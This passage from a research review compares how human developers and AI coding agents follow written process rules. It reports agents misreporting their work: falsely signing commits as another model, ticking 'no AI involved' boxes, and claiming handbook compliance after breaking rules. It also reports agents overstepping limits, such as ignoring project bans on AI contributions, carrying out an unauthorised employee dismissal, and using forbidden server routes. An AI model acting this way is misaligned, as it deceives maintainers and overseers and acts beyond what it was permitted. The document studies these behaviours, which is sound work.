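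A lack of comments is harder to interpret, because a reviewer can read a one-line correction properly and have nothing to add. At Google, more than 10% of changes altered a single line, and over 80% of changes needed at most one round of responses to comments. When Sadowski and colleagues asked developers about a recent review, 34 of the 43 who rated the amount of feedback put it midway between too little and too much. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024), a follow-up to *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells*, compares reviews with and without comments to help identify careless approvals.

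### Failing and neglected checks

Human reviewers can get tired or approve a colleague's work out of politeness. Automatic checks avoid those problems, but people can ignore the results. *Continuous Integration Theater* (Felidré, Furtado and colleagues, 2019) looked for improper use of continuous integration (CI) in 1,270 open-source projects, written mainly in Ruby or Java, that used the Travis CI service between 2012 and 2016.

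When a build breaks, meaning the software no longer compiles or passes its checks, CI advocates expect the team to fix it right away. About 85% of the projects had at least one build that stayed broken for more than four days.

That figure makes neglect look more common than it was, because a project counted if it had even one slow repair in several years. At most a quarter of the broken builds in the study took longer than four days to fix, which is why the researchers chose that limit. Large projects typically fixed theirs the same day, while very small ones took about 20 days on average. Felidré and colleagues suggest that small projects may depend on a single contributor and have few users waiting for a repair.

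They also report that about 60% of projects committed code too infrequently, which they defined as below the sample average of 2.36 commits per day. CI guidance asks developers to integrate their work at least once a day, so a project with two commits a day could follow the guidance and still fall below the threshold. The 60% figure is therefore not a useful measure of adherence.

Checks can also pass when the tests run little of the code. In the 51 projects with data on test coverage, the tests ran 79% of the code on average, but only 4% in one Java project.

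Some projects set up CI and then apparently never used it. Felidré and colleagues cite a study by Vasilescu and co-workers of more than 200 active GitHub projects. It found that 92% of the projects had configured Travis CI, but 45% of those had no recorded builds.

None of these studies measures how often people merge a change while its checks are failing. The nearest evidence is a survey by Zampetti and co-workers, also cited by Felidré and colleagues, in which 11 of 13 developers said the build result influenced the reviewer's decision. Respondents also said most reviewers reject a pull request with a failing build. These are only 13 developers' accounts of what reviewers usually do, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

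There is even less evidence about checks that run on a programmer's own machine before a commit. Google's developers can explicitly override a failed check, but Sadowski and colleagues don't report how often they do. Git, the most widely used system for storing code history, has an option to skip these local checks, but the repository doesn't record its use, so claims about how often people skip them rest on anecdotes.

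Contributors may not always know what the checks require. Elazhary and colleagues read 72 guidelines and found that only 31% mentioned CI, and then only as a way to run tests.

### Choosing a comparison for agents

The closest human comparison for an agent that works behind a review gate is with developers on Qt and ITK, where 96% to 98% of commits had a review. An agent with only a context file to follow is more like a contributor with only a CONTRIBUTING.md file. Developers seem to follow the rules much less often under those conditions, but no study here measures this well enough to give a reliable percentage.

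The table lists the rates with their denominators and shows whether anyone required the step.

| What the researchers counted | Rate | Denominator | Was the step required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that diverged from their guidelines (Elazhary and colleagues) | About 68% | 53 GitHub projects | In written guidelines |
| Commits with no linked pull request (Elazhary and colleagues) | Mean 93%, median 99% | Each project's commits over four weeks | In about two-thirds of the projects |
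| Reviewed code (Imtiaz and Williams) | Median 27% | Changed lines in each update | Always required by 12.5% of surveyed maintainers |
| Fully reviewed updates (Imtiaz and Williams) | 11% | 24,610 package updates | As above |
| Commits with a review, Qt and ITK (McIntosh and colleagues) | 96–98% | Commits in each of three releases | Tool could enforce it; exact rules not reported |
| Commits with a review, VTK (McIntosh and colleagues) | 39% | 1,431 commits | As above |
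| Changes at Google without a review | Not measured | – | Yes |
| Cases that skipped planning (Lemos, reported by Doğan and Tüzün) | 25.2% | Cases examined at one company | Yes |
| Reviews with any of seven bad habits (Doğan and Tüzün) | 72.2% | 226,292 reviews | Varied by project and habit |
| Shallow reviews (Chouchen and colleagues) | 14% | 100 OpenStack reviews | Not reported |
| Projects that ever left a build broken for over four days (Felidré and colleagues) | About 85% | 1,270 projects with CI | Recommended practice |
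| Projects with CI set up but no recorded builds (Vasilescu, reported by Felidré and colleagues) | 45% | Projects configured for Travis CI | Not reported |
| Merges despite failing checks | Not measured | – | – |
| Local checks bypassed | Not measured | – | – |

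## How often coding agents follow written process rules

A context file contains a project's written rules for coding agents, but often nothing blocks work that ignores them. Researchers have studied how well agents follow such rules by checking agents' commits in real projects and by logging what agents did on test tasks. Adherence ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on what the rule required, which model was used and how the rule was given to the model.

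### Turning context files into tests

The main field evidence comes from Voria and colleagues, who matched 621 versions of context files with 6,541 commits that the coding agents GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex had made in 268 repositories. They kept only commits with strong signs of an agent's authorship, such as a bot account, to avoid counting people's work.

A language model then extracted 14,902 candidate instructions, about 24 per file. The researchers kept an instruction if it was explicit, described something concrete that an agent could do, and would leave evidence in the project's files. This left 6,552 instructions. The true number is probably lower, because in a sample that a researcher checked by hand, the model correctly classified whether an instruction would leave evidence only 85% of the time, and most of its errors were instructions wrongly marked as leaving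 evidence.

Next, for each instruction, a model wrote ten scripts to check compliance and ten pairs of invented commits to test the scripts on. In each pair, one commit followed the instruction and the other broke it. If the rule was to write function names in camel case, the first commit might add a function called addTax and the second a function called add_tax. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and its results largely matched another script's.

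Finally, they ran each accepted script on the agent commits that were made under that version of the context file and changed a relevant type of file. Half of the rules had no such commits.

| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the context files | 14,902 |
| Explicit, concrete and likely to leave evidence | 6,552 |
| Script accepted | 4,123 |
| Tested on at least one relevant commit | 2,053 |

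The tested rules are only 14% of the instructions the model extracted, and many of the untested ones are steps in a mandated process. The files contained 767 clear instructions about building and running the software, but only 189 of them would leave evidence in the files. The results are therefore better evidence of what code agents write than of the steps they take while writing it.

### Always or never

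On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. Each rule has equal weight in this average, whether it applied to one commit or a hundred.

Few rules had a compliance rate near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some.

The split is partly due to how few relevant commits each rule had. The typical rule had three, and about a quarter of the rules had only one, so those rules could only have a rate of 0% or 100%. But even among rules with at least five relevant commits, 86% were at one extreme or the other. A team that checks a few rules and finds that its agent follows them therefore learns little about whether it follows the rest.

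The scripts made mistakes in both directions. Most scripts reported "followed" by default. The filter by file type could not exclude commits that changed the right type of file for an unrelated reason, and any such commits made the agents appear more compliant than they were.

Other scripts were too strict. A researcher read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) checked what the instruction required. The most common error was to treat an example as the rule. If the instruction in a context file is to give test files names "like test_login.py", a faulty script might require that exact name and fail an agent that had correctly created test_payment.py.

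The scripts also checked each changed file as a whole, so an agent's result could reflect violations or compliant code that someone else had already put in the file.

Voria and colleagues can't tell whether these errors raise or lower the average. They describe the 59.8% as optimistic in places, but that accounts only for the permissive scripts. The errors may also have exaggerated the split between the extremes, because a script that requires the wrong file name will fail almost every commit and a permissive one will pass almost every commit, even if the agent's real behaviour varies. The study is good evidence that agents often break written rules, but the true average could be well above or below 60%.

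### Rules about process, and differences between products

Adherence varied between types of rule. The table shows the six categories with at least 50 tested rules.

| Type of rule | Rules tested | Mean adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
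| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Agents followed development-process rules, such as how to format commit messages and name branches, less often than any other category of rule. This category is the closest to the subject of this report. In the full sample, the difference in compliance between these rules and three of the other categories was statistically significant.

That result did not hold up in the researchers' sensitivity check, which left out rules with little evidence. Requiring at least three relevant commits left only 14 development-process rules, and requiring at least five left seven. Their average adherence fell to 25.0% and then 21.4%, so the gap remained, but with so few rules it could have arisen by chance. Agents followed testing rules less often than rules about implementation details, and this was the only difference between categories that held up throughout.

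Copilot followed 66.0% of its rules on average, Claude Code 52.2% and Codex 51.2%. Copilot's lead over Claude Code held up in the sensitivity check, but its lead over Codex, which had only 117 tested rules, did not. Even the lead over Claude Code doesn't show that Copilot is better at following rules, because each product's context files contained a different mix of rules and the researchers did not adjust for this. Copilot's rules may have been easier to follow.

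### Rules that agents never read

In real projects, researchers can't control which rules an agent sees. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes a controlled test of whether agents follow open-source projects' rules on AI-generated contributions. The benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, contains 106 issues from 49 repositories. For each issue, the agent received a description of the problem and a copy of the repository from before the fix. It had to produce commits and a pull request description, as a real contributor would.

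Each issue tested one of four rules:

- **Disclose:** say truthfully that an AI helped.
- **Verify:** run the checks that the project requires.
- **Refuse:** do not contribute, because the project bans AI-generated changes.
- **Hand off:** leave a particular step, such as opening the pull request, to a person.

Disclosure and verification are step-adding rules, while refusal and hand-off are restraint rules.

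A program scored whatever it could read directly from the logs, and a language model judged the rest using written criteria. The standard for verification was lenient, since an agent passed if it ran any of the required checks, even if the check failed. Under the strict standard for refusal, an agent had to decline the work and give the project's policy as its reason. Partial compliance counted as a violation, so an agent that wrote the patch and warned its user not to submit it would apparently have failed.

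In the first round, the agents got no help finding the rules, and none of the four complied with a restraint rule in any run. GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes contributed nothing to a project with a ban, but only because it hadn't solved the problem, so Yang and colleagues counted those runs as neither compliance nor violation. The agents disclosed AI help in 17% to 40% of runs, and their verification rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 92% for GPT-5.5.

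The logs show that the agents rarely knew what the rules were. When the harness did not load the rule automatically, they opened the file containing it in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). Of the 248 violations, 242 came from runs in which the agent never opened that file. These 242 still count as violations under the definition used here, as they would for a person who never opened CONTRIBUTING.md, but in these cases the agents failed to look for the rules rather than disregarding rules they had read.

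The good results don't show obedience either. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks so often because it tends to run checks anyway.

### Reminders, quoted rules and feedback

Yang and colleagues then tried three ways of bringing the rule to the agent's attention. The first was a one-sentence reminder in AGENTS.md that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the project's AI policy. The second was to put the exact wording of the rule in AGENTS.md, so the agent no longer had to find it. The third was feedback after the agent had finished unaided. If it had broken the rule, they sent it a message that named the rule and gave it one chance to fix the submission.

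| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | Reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| | Quoted rule | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| | Feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Verify | Unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| | Quoted rule | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
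| | Feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Refuse | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| | Quoted rule | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | Feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Hand off | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The feedback percentages include the runs that complied without it. Most of the other cells are based on 25 to 30 runs, so differences of a few points are not meaningful. The hand-off cells are based on only nine or ten runs.

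Quoting the disclosure rule helped three of the four agents, but neither quoting nor the reminder improved verification. The paper's table shows that only feedback raised verification to at least 90%, although the introduction suggests that all three methods did.

GPT-5.3-Codex almost never ran the verification checks, with or without the written rule, but it ran them in all 27 runs where feedback pointed out the omission, so it was able to do the step. A message about a specific mistake seems to work better than a general rule at the start of the session. However, the feedback in this experiment was always correct and named the exact rule, which is more than a team can expect from an ordinary automatic checker.

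Feedback was less effective for disclosure when agents gave false information. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as "Claude", the name of a rival company's model. GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% compliance because Yang and colleagues counted this as a violation. Some agents also ticked a box in the pull request form stating that no AI was involved.

### Rules that tell the agent to stop

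The restraint rules had much less effect. With the ban quoted in AGENTS.md, three of the agents never refused, and GPT-5.5 refused in only three of 30 runs. When told in feedback to withdraw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in seven of 30 runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

Yang and colleagues suggest that agents will extend their work when told to but won't undo it. This fits the feedback results but can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers quoted the ban in AGENTS.md, the agent saw it before it had done any work to undo.

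A project's ban also conflicts with the user's request for a fix. Ding and colleagues tested conflicts between two sources of instructions in a companion set to OctoBench, which has 32 tasks. When the user's request clashed with the project's documentation, the eight models followed the user's request between 67% and 96% of the time. An agent that contributes to a project despite a ban may therefore be ranking its instructions as its user would want, but for the project's maintainers the contribution is still a violation.

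The rates of zero are uncertain. An agent that complies in none of 30 runs could still have a true compliance rate as high as 11.6%, and one that complies in none of nine could have a rate as high as 33.6%. Yang and colleagues also argue that more capable models resist bans more strongly, partly because GPT-5.5 withdrew in none of 30 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in two. That difference could easily be due to chance, and GPT-5.5 was the only agent to refuse before receiving feedback.

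The human studies described so far did not test whether people drop a task because a rule forbids it, so they provide no human rate to compare with these figures.

Agents seem to follow rules better when the rules forbid a shortcut without changing the task. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) built small projects in which the agent could get past an obstacle by doing something forbidden. In one project, the approved way of reaching a server failed, and the documentation listed an older route marked "do not use". A filter blocked and recorded forbidden requests. Across 90 steps, three agents attempted a forbidden request in five, all by OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. In 45 separate runs without the filter, forbidden requests reached the server in 7.

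Dhuri gave the agents a one-page rules file in half of the 90 steps. The agents made two of the five attempts with the file and three without it. Five attempts are far too few to show whether the file had any effect.

### Newer models and the wording of a rule

Anthropic and OpenAI have released several generations of models since those in RepoComplianceBench. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the newer ones, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, along with two open-weight models. The researchers used 86 programming tasks from ten repositories that already had context files, and added one rule to the end of each file. The rule required the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" directly under the first line of every Python function it added or changed.

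This demand is trivial but useful for measurement, because no agent would write that comment out of habit. If the comment appears, the rule must be the reason. A session counted as a violation if the agent left the comment out of even one function it changed.

The researchers wrote the rule in four ways, all of which required the same behaviour, and ran every task three times with each.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
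|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment …" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify a function …" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify a function without …" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The rule is easy to understand and takes seconds to carry out, but even the best combination failed to follow it in more than a fifth of sessions. The open-weight models hardly followed it. They ran in a different harness from the Claude models, so the harness may be part of the reason.

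Changing a rule's wording had little effect on Opus 5 but a large effect on Sonnet 5. Both models, and gpt-oss-120b, followed the rule less often when it was written as an "if" statement than when it was written as a plain order. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent must first notice that the condition applies, which gives it an extra chance to overlook the rule.

Rewording the rule from an order to a prohibition cut Sonnet 5's adherence from 71.6% to 17.3%. The rule still added a step, since the agent could comply by writing a comment. So some models may have trouble with prohibitive wording as well as with being told to stop doing something. But the researchers tried only one sentence for each style, and the sentences also differed in length, so another "never" sentence might have done better.

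Other features of a context file seem to matter less. Tsuchida and colleagues cite an experiment by McMillan in which adherence did not change with the file's length or structure, the rule's position, or the presence of a conflicting rule.

### Finishing the job without keeping every rule

The experiments so far tested one rule at a time. In a real project, an agent has to follow many at once, which is much harder. On OctoBench, agents passed most single checks but few whole tasks. These scores compare following one rule with following all of them and don't measure whether the code worked, although Ding and colleagues present the result as a gap between solving tasks and following rules.

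Feedback also helped less when there were many rules. When an agent failed some of the checks on a task, Ding and colleagues told it which ones and had it try again. The share of tasks with no violations rose by 7 to 17 percentage points across the four models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but its share rose only from 38% to 46%.

A model's adherence rate can also depend on the harness it runs in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 17% of tasks without a violation in Claude Code but 4% in Kilo, another harness.

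*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in office work. It placed agents in 65 simulated company settings, with email, calendars and spreadsheets, and asked them to do routine jobs in fields such as insurance and medical billing. A company handbook of 20 to 124 pages set out the procedure. Programs checked about 13 criteria per task, and more than a quarter of the criteria tested whether the agent had avoided something forbidden.

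Claude Fable 5, the best of the 20 models tested by July 2026, met every criterion in 36.2% of its attempts. The best model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 23.5%. As with OctoBench, missing one criterion fails the whole attempt, so these rates are lower than the rates at which the agents follow single rules.

Many attempts failed by missing a single criterion. Allowing one miss roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.8's score, from 21.9% to 46%. However, the missed criterion was often an important one, such as getting an approval or leaving certain records alone.

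One task shows that an agent can do a job efficiently and still break the most important rule. The handbook allowed staff to begin dismissing an employee only with written authorisation from one of two named people. A vice president who was not one of them sent an email ordering an immediate dismissal. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every attempt the researchers examined, cutting off the employee's access and announcing the departure to colleagues. In one attempt it searched for the authorisation, found none, and went ahead anyway. As with the bans on AI contributions, the agent followed a direct request despite a standing rule that required it to stop.

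At the end of nearly every failed attempt, the agent reported that it had followed the handbook, so these reports are useless as a measure of adherence.

Coding agents, too, can solve a task despite working badly. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study by Sahoo and co-workers, which found that in 10.7% of runs that solved the task, the agent had worked badly, for example by retrying blindly or never verifying the result. Anyone who looked only at the finished code would have missed this, though the agents may not have broken any rule they were given.

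An agent can also fail a task because it follows a rule. Dhuri's rules file required agents to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add idempotency keys (labels that let a server recognise a repeated request), which the tasks did not ask for. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and two other agents did only what the task asked. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule about keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. Dhuri had written those tests to favour the task over the file, so a team that wanted the keys would have marked Codex right and the other three agents wrong. An adherence rate means little if the rules contradict each other and nobody has said which takes priority.

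### Whether agents told to use TDD write the test first

Researchers have logged how people work when told to use TDD. There seems to be no published equivalent for agents, although their logs would make one easy to produce.

Developers do give agents such instructions, though even a strict instruction is not evidence that agents follow it. A strict example in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) forbids the agent to write any production code except to make a failing test pass. The agent has to run each new test and confirm that it fails for the right reason, then write as little code as possible, run the tests again and tidy up only what it has just written. These rules are even more demanding than the strict pattern that Beller and colleagues looked for in programmers' editors.

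*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often agents follow test-driven development (TDD). It examines 5,000 logs of agents working on 500 real problems from GitHub projects, and records which test files the agents wrote and when they ran them. It also compares ordinary runs with runs in which the prompt encouraged or discouraged new tests. But encouraging an agent to write tests is different from requiring it to write them first, so these runs don't measure how often agents follow TDD.

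Researchers could calculate such a score for agents from similar logs by classifying cycles as the plug-in in Bari did, though the method would need some changes. The study of agents' tests detects only commands that write a complete test file, so it would miss a test that an agent added to an existing file. An agent can also write a whole feature in one edit, so its session might contain a single cycle and score 100% or 0% depending on the order of two actions. To judge whether the agent was working in short steps, researchers would also have to look at how much code it wrote for each test.

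Until someone does this, nobody can say whether agents follow a TDD rule better than the students in Bari or the professionals in Fucci and colleagues' study did.

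## People and agents compared in the same repositories

Subtracting one published rate from another is a poor way to compare people and agents. For example, newly trained professionals complied with TDD in 66% of their work episodes, while agents followed the average testing rule in a context file in 49% of the relevant commits. The difference of 17 percentage points means very little because the first figure comes from editor logs of one exercise with one rule, and the second from commits made under 270 rules in many projects.

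Comparing people and agents in the same repository removes many of these differences. Both work with the same test tools, written rules and reviewers, and researchers can measure both the same way. But people and agents may still get different tasks, and whoever supervises an agent affects what it submits.

### How pooling hides a difference

Combining results from all the projects can give the wrong answer, even if every project has work by both people and agents. This invented example shows how many changes came with tests in two projects.

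| Project | People's changes with tests | Agents' changes with tests |
|---|---|---|
| A, strict about tests | 210 of 300 (70%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| B, relaxed about tests | 30 of 100 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Both together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

The agents are ten points ahead of people in each project but level with them overall, because half of the agents' changes are in project B, the relaxed one, compared with a quarter of the people's. If agents made four-fifths of their changes in project B and their rate in each project stayed the same, their overall figure would fall to 48% and they would look worse than people.

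### Agents add more tests but maintain fewer

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of testing, found something very similar. It examined 114,134 pull requests that changed Java code and were merged in 391 GitHub repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. It classed 18,375 as agent-supported because they showed signs of one of five coding agents, such as an agent's account, a typical branch name or a co-author line. The other 95,759 showed no such signs. Every repository had at least ten pull requests of each kind.

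Pooled across repositories, the two groups changed test code about equally often: 60.1% of agent-supported pull requests did so, and 59.4% of the others. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that gave each repository its own baseline and its own difference between the groups:

log-odds of changing tests = repository's baseline + repository's difference if an agent took part + effect of the change's size

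The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The model accounts for size because larger changes are more likely to include tests, and the agent-supported changes were larger (a median of 93 changed lines against 52).

Within the same repository, the odds that a pull request changed tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part. For a 50-line change in a typical repository, the statistical model predicts that 56.4% of agent-supported pull requests change tests, compared with 43.8% of the others. Across all sizes, the figures are 55.0% and 45.8%, a difference of about nine percentage points.

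The raw percentages within each repository also support the model's result. The agent-supported figure was higher in 272 repositories and lower in 114. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests*, an earlier study by the same group (Milanese, Vitale and colleagues, 2026), pooled repositories and found rates of 42.9% and 40.0%. Pooling hid the gap because agents did much of their work in repositories where tests changed less often.

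The odds ratio varies widely around the average, with an estimated range of 0.24 to 11.33 for 95% of repositories, so in some projects agent-supported changes include tests much less often than people's. In the third of repositories where people tested most, the median difference was 2.7 points, compared with 13.8 points in the middle third. Agents, or the developers directing them, may be following each project's habits.

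Agents would probably do better than people under a rule that every change needs a new test, but worse under a rule that developers must keep existing tests up to date. Among pull requests that changed both tests and production code, 43.3% of the agent-supported ones added a test that called the changed code, about nine percentage points more than the human ones. But the agent-supported pull requests less often modified such a test (21.7% against 26.4%) or deleted one (3.7% against 4.6%).

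Milanese and colleagues suggest that adding a test is easier than modifying one because the agent can work from the current change. To modify an old test, it has to find out what the test checks and whether anyone still needs it. They cite a benchmark by Shang and co-workers in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but didn't check the new behaviour. Those tests produce no error message for the agent to work from. Developers may also ask agents for new tests more often than for changes to old ones, which the repository data can't rule out.

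Test methods added in agent-supported pull requests lacked an explicit check of the result less often than those people added (6.4% versus 10.6%). But people's tests called helper functions somewhat more often, and the researchers did not count checks inside those functions. In pull requests that changed only tests, the agents' tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they touched, compared with 55.6% for people's tests. This coverage comparison is weak because only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups.

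### Tests that use stand-ins

Tests that use mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a database or a web service, are fast and repeatable, but they can also pass when the real component would have failed. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, looked for mocks in about 1.25 million commits made in 2025. The commits came from 2,168 repositories that had configuration files for coding agents and were written mainly in TypeScript, JavaScript or Python.

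Among commits that touched tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. These figures pool commits from all the repositories, which makes the gap look bigger. In the 179 repositories where agents were most active, the median rates were 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else. In 282 repositories with less agent activity, the medians were 27% and 24%, a difference that Hora and Robbes call negligible.

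They also found that 23% of agents' commits touched tests, against 13% of other commits, but they did not repeat that comparison within repositories or adjust for commit size. Of the 2,168 repositories, 949 had no identifiable agent commits, so the 13% partly reflects differences between projects. The direction agrees with the Java results, but the ten-point gap is less reliable than the nine-point gap there.

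The Java study found no clear difference between people and agents in how often their new tests created mocks, although its estimate was imprecise. Agents therefore seem to use mocks only modestly more than people do, and perhaps only in certain languages or in projects where agents do a lot of the work.

### When a tidy description looks like discipline

A test file is only one sign that somebody has checked a change. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) looked for other signs in 1,454 matched pairs of pull requests from 741 repositories. Each pair had one pull request by an agent and one by a person, opened in the same repository within 90 days of each other and as close in size as possible.

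Their tool, also called VeeReview, compares four kinds of work with the evidence each should have. A stated requirement should have evidence that the change meets it, and a change to the system's overall behaviour should have a test of the whole system. A change to an interface between components should have an integration test, which runs those components together. A change to the logic of one small piece of code should have a unit test, which checks that piece alone.

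A language model judged the first three. A fixed rule checked for unit tests by looking for a test in the change or an existing test file with a related name, so the wording of the pull request could not affect that result.

Before the main analysis, Dautovi and Wu registered a prediction that agents would leave more work without matching evidence than people would. They found that people left more in all four categories, although the difference for interfaces could have been due to chance. The table shows how often the evidence was present when the tool marked the category as applicable.

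| Evidence | Agents | People | Gap in points | Adjusted for issue links and size | Also adjusted for tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement met | 26.8% | 10.0% | +16.8 | +7.2 | +6.8 |
| System test | 33.0% | 15.0% | +18.0 | +12.7 | +10.7 |
| Integration test | 28.0% | 11.7% | +16.3 | +13.0 | +10.8 |
| Unit test (fixed rule) | 57.7% | 51.6% | +6.1 | +3.1 | −1.2 |

The first three rows are weak evidence that agents verify more. To check the tool, the researchers had two people label 25 pull requests and required at least 80% agreement in each category. The tool agreed with the final labels between 4% and 60% of the time. The two people hardly agreed with each other either, scoring 0.154 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The categories may be too vague to judge consistently.

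The tool was also inconsistent. The researchers ran it three times on each of 19 pull requests, and the verdicts differed in a quarter of the comparisons between identical runs.

Presentation could explain some of the agents' apparent advantage. Their pull requests linked to an issue 29.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% for people. A reader can learn from a link what a change is for, but not whether anyone checked the result. Linking rates also vary greatly by product. In the full sample of agents' work, Copilot linked an issue in 80.7% of its pull requests and Codex in 1.0%.

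*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) gives another reason to suspect presentation. Ghaleb trained a program to distinguish agents' pull requests from people's. It scored 0.85 out of 1 using only the title and description, but 0.65 using only the code. A language model that uses the description to judge how well somebody verified a change is therefore relying on the part where agents and people differ most.

The unit-test rule avoids that problem, and its gap was much smaller. After adjusting for issue links, size and the presence of tests, the gap fell to −1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −3.9 to +2.4. But the rule checks for tests, so adjusting for them removes part of what it measures. Without the adjustment for tests, the gap was +3.1 points, with an interval from −0.4 to +7.1. Both intervals include zero, but a small advantage for agents is possible. The rule also matched the final human labels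 only 44% of the time, so it is consistent but not necessarily accurate.

These results fit the Java study better than they first appear to. In the matched pairs, 32.5% of agents' pull requests and 23.7% of people's contained tests, again a gap of about nine points. Existing related tests also count under the rule, which probably helps people more because they add fewer new tests.

A careful-looking pull request can therefore pass for disciplined work. Dautovi and Wu can't prove that the descriptions swayed their judge, but a team that grades agents this way risks having its judge swayed too. Agents that broke the rules in a company handbook also nearly always reported that they had followed them. Comparisons are safer when they use rules that a program can check against the files or the command log.

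### Who reviews agents' work

Agents' pull requests are about as likely as people's to get a human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in repositories that had both, using AIDev, a large public collection of agents' pull requests that also includes a smaller sample of people's.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
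|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 2,781 | 1,924 |
| Reviewed only by AI | 3,939 | 1,932 |
| Reviewed only by people | 552 | 920 |
| Reviewed by both | 2,344 | 798 |
| Any recorded review | 71.08% | 65.48% |
| Any human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Agents' pull requests were slightly more likely than people's to have a recorded review, but in both groups more than half of the reviewed pull requests had only AI reviewers. A person took part in reviewing 2,896 of the agents' pull requests and 1,718 of the people's, or about three in ten in each group.

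A person who took part didn't necessarily assess the code. About 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. The remaining human comments include short messages such as "LGTM" and "thanks". Agents' changes may therefore get less human scrutiny even though the participation rates match. However, Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so they missed reviewers who read a change and approved it without commenting.

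The choice of repositories makes a big difference here too. In the shared repositories, agents' pull requests had a recorded review more often than people's. Across all the repositories with agents' work, including those without any human pull requests in the sample, the agents' rate was only 38.6%. Comparing that with the 65.5% for people would suggest that teams neglect agents' work. The researchers pooled the shared repositories, so the near-equal rates of human review could hide a difference within individual projects, as in the invented example. They also did not adjust for the size of the changes.

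*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses open-source AI research repositories from early 2024 to mid-2026. The review rate for pull requests without detected AI use stayed at about 80%, while human review became less common as signs of automation increased. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with AI use and to 46% for those without, so reviewers seem to be paying less attention to each line whether or not AI was used.

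A missing review is also weak evidence about the discipline of the person or agent who wrote the change. An author can ask for a review but can't make a colleague do it. If a project requires approval before a merge, whoever merges the change without it breaks the rule, and that isn't always the author. Some of the pull requests in AIDev were never merged, so leaving them unreviewed would not break such a rule. Review coverage was also patchy before agents arrived.

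### AI use in the human group

All these comparisons need a group of changes made by people, which is getting harder to find because a developer can run an agent privately and submit the result under their own name. Ghaleb searched the 6,618 pull requests labelled as human in AIDev and found explicit signs of AI authorship in 334 (5.0%), such as a line naming an AI tool as co-author. His program, which ignored those signs, classed 10.5% as more likely written by an agent than by a person. He treats this as an upper bound, but the program's examples of human work came from the same mislabelled sample, so the true share could be higher.

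Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests (15.8%) from the same human sample, but that number includes work by ordinary bots as well as AI agents. Dautovi and Wu excluded anyone who had used an agent in the same repository, which is a stricter filter but still misses AI help that left no trace there.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examines 281 AI contribution policies from popular open-source projects and finds that 48.8% require disclosure of AI use. Under many of the other policies, developers may use an agent without disclosing it. Even where disclosure is required, agents often omit it.

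In the simplest case, hidden AI use makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose that a share *c* of the "human" changes really came from agents, and that these agents test as often as the ones researchers can identify. Then:

observed gap = (1 − *c*) × true gap

If 10% of the human group had secretly used agents (*c* = 10%), the true gap in the Java study would be about 10.2 points instead of the measured 9.2. If half had, it would be 18.4 points.

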